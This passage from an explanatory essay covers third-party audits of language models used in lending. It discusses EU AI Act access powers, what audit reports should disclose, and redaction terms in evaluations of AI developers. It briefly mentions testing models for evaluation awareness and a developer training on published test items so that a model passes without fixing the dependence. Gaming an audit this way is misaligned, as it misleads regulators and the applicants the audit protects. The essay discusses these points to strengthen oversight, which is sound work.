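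The requirement to reassess a modified system matters to the dispute over hidden dependence because a model may treat groups equally only under its current prompt. But rewriting the prompt may not count as a substantial modification, in which case a bank that wants to catch any resulting unequal treatment would have to repeat its tests more often than the law requires.

The European Commission has had the power to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate a model, restrict its sale and fine the provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act lets it request access to the model through an interface or other technical means, including source code. That wording seems broad enough to cover activation measurements and steering. However, the Commission would be checking whether the developer meets its duties, not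 whether a particular bank's loan decisions are fair.

Developers can use a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply. Under the code, monitoring the most capable models after release includes giving independent evaluators access to the strongest versions, the versions with the fewest safeguards and, where available, the models' written reasoning. An evaluator who also wanted activations would have to argue that adequate access includes them. The code concentrates on large-scale dangers, such as loss of control over AI, so a white-box test of evaluation awareness would fit its purposes better than a test of how gender affects lending decisions.

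Rights to an explanation could give internal evidence a larger role. Casper and colleagues note that people harmed by automated decisions may be entitled to an explanation in some jurisdictions, including the EU. They also cite a report in which NIST, the US standards institute, stresses that explanations should correctly reflect the reason for an output. That standard concerns the process behind a decision as well as the outcome. However, the slope in the 2026 audit wouldn't explain one person's rejection, because it is an average over many applicants. To explain a single rejection, the bank could swap details in the application, or patch activations between two versions of it.

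### What a report should disclose

Casper and colleagues conclude that nobody can properly interpret an audit without knowing what access the auditors had and which methods they used. Readers of a sensitivity score need enough detail to recalculate it, or at least to see where it could be wrong.

| What to disclose | What a reader can then check |
|---|---|
| The model version, the full prompt and any filters around the model | Whether the bank still uses the system that the auditor tested |
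| The texts behind the concept direction, the layer and the extraction method | Whether another team finds a similar direction |
| How the auditor set one unit of steering strength | Whether the push is as large as differences between real applications |
| The output at every strength, for each applicant | Whether opposite effects cancel out, or the response bends |
| The same outputs for random and unrelated directions | Whether the effect is specific to the concept |
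| Matched-pair results on the same applications | Whether ordinary changes to the text have a similar effect |
| Every direction, layer and threshold tried, with the date of the final choice | Whether the auditor or the bank selected a convenient result |
| Payments, refused requests and redactions | How far the developer shaped the audit |

The results for unrelated directions can also show how strict the threshold is. Cen and Alur connect an audit's threshold to how often it would fail a system that complies or pass one that doesn't. If an auditor tests 200 irrelevant directions and 10 produce slopes above the threshold, the false-alarm rate is about 5%. Reporting that rate helps readers judge a failure on the gender direction, but it doesn't measure how often the audit would miss a real dependence.

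Auditors of a closed model may be unable to publish everything. In November, METR assessed how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, and it had the right to disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them. It published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

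That table helps readers decide how much to trust METR, but it doesn't let them check the reasoning. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that opaque judgement is a poor basis for developing safety standards. Cotra worries that people talk about "auditing" before the science can support it, because companies rarely make structured claims about risk that can be clearly verified or falsified, and methods for measuring risk remain unsettled. A requirement such as "gender changes the risk score by less than 1 point" is much easier to test than "the model is safe". But the claim is only as clear as its definition of a change in gender, so the report has to include the concept direction and the scale.

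The OpenAI agreements contain useful precedents for reporting limits. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls it essential that Apollo has the right to explain publicly the conditions and limitations of its work. Mowshowitz quotes Apollo's terms, under which OpenAI can't request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish a finding based on conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm a finding, Apollo may report the refusal.

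Transluce plans to report what access it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions. It will document its working conditions using AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum. It will also give the unredacted findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. A bank's auditor could similarly give a regulator the details that a developer won't let it publish.

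Access and disclosure don't guarantee that a second team would get the same result. In EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Irene Solaiman, policy chief of the AI platform Hugging Face, says expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. For a closed model, the developer could save a copy of the tested version and let another auditor rerun the same code under the same confidentiality terms.

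Full publication also has a drawback: a developer could train its next model on the published applications and pass the same test without fixing the dependence. An auditor could publish the method and half of the applications, and withhold the other half for the next audit. If the score then improves on the published half but not on the withheld half, the improvement probably comes from training on the published applications.
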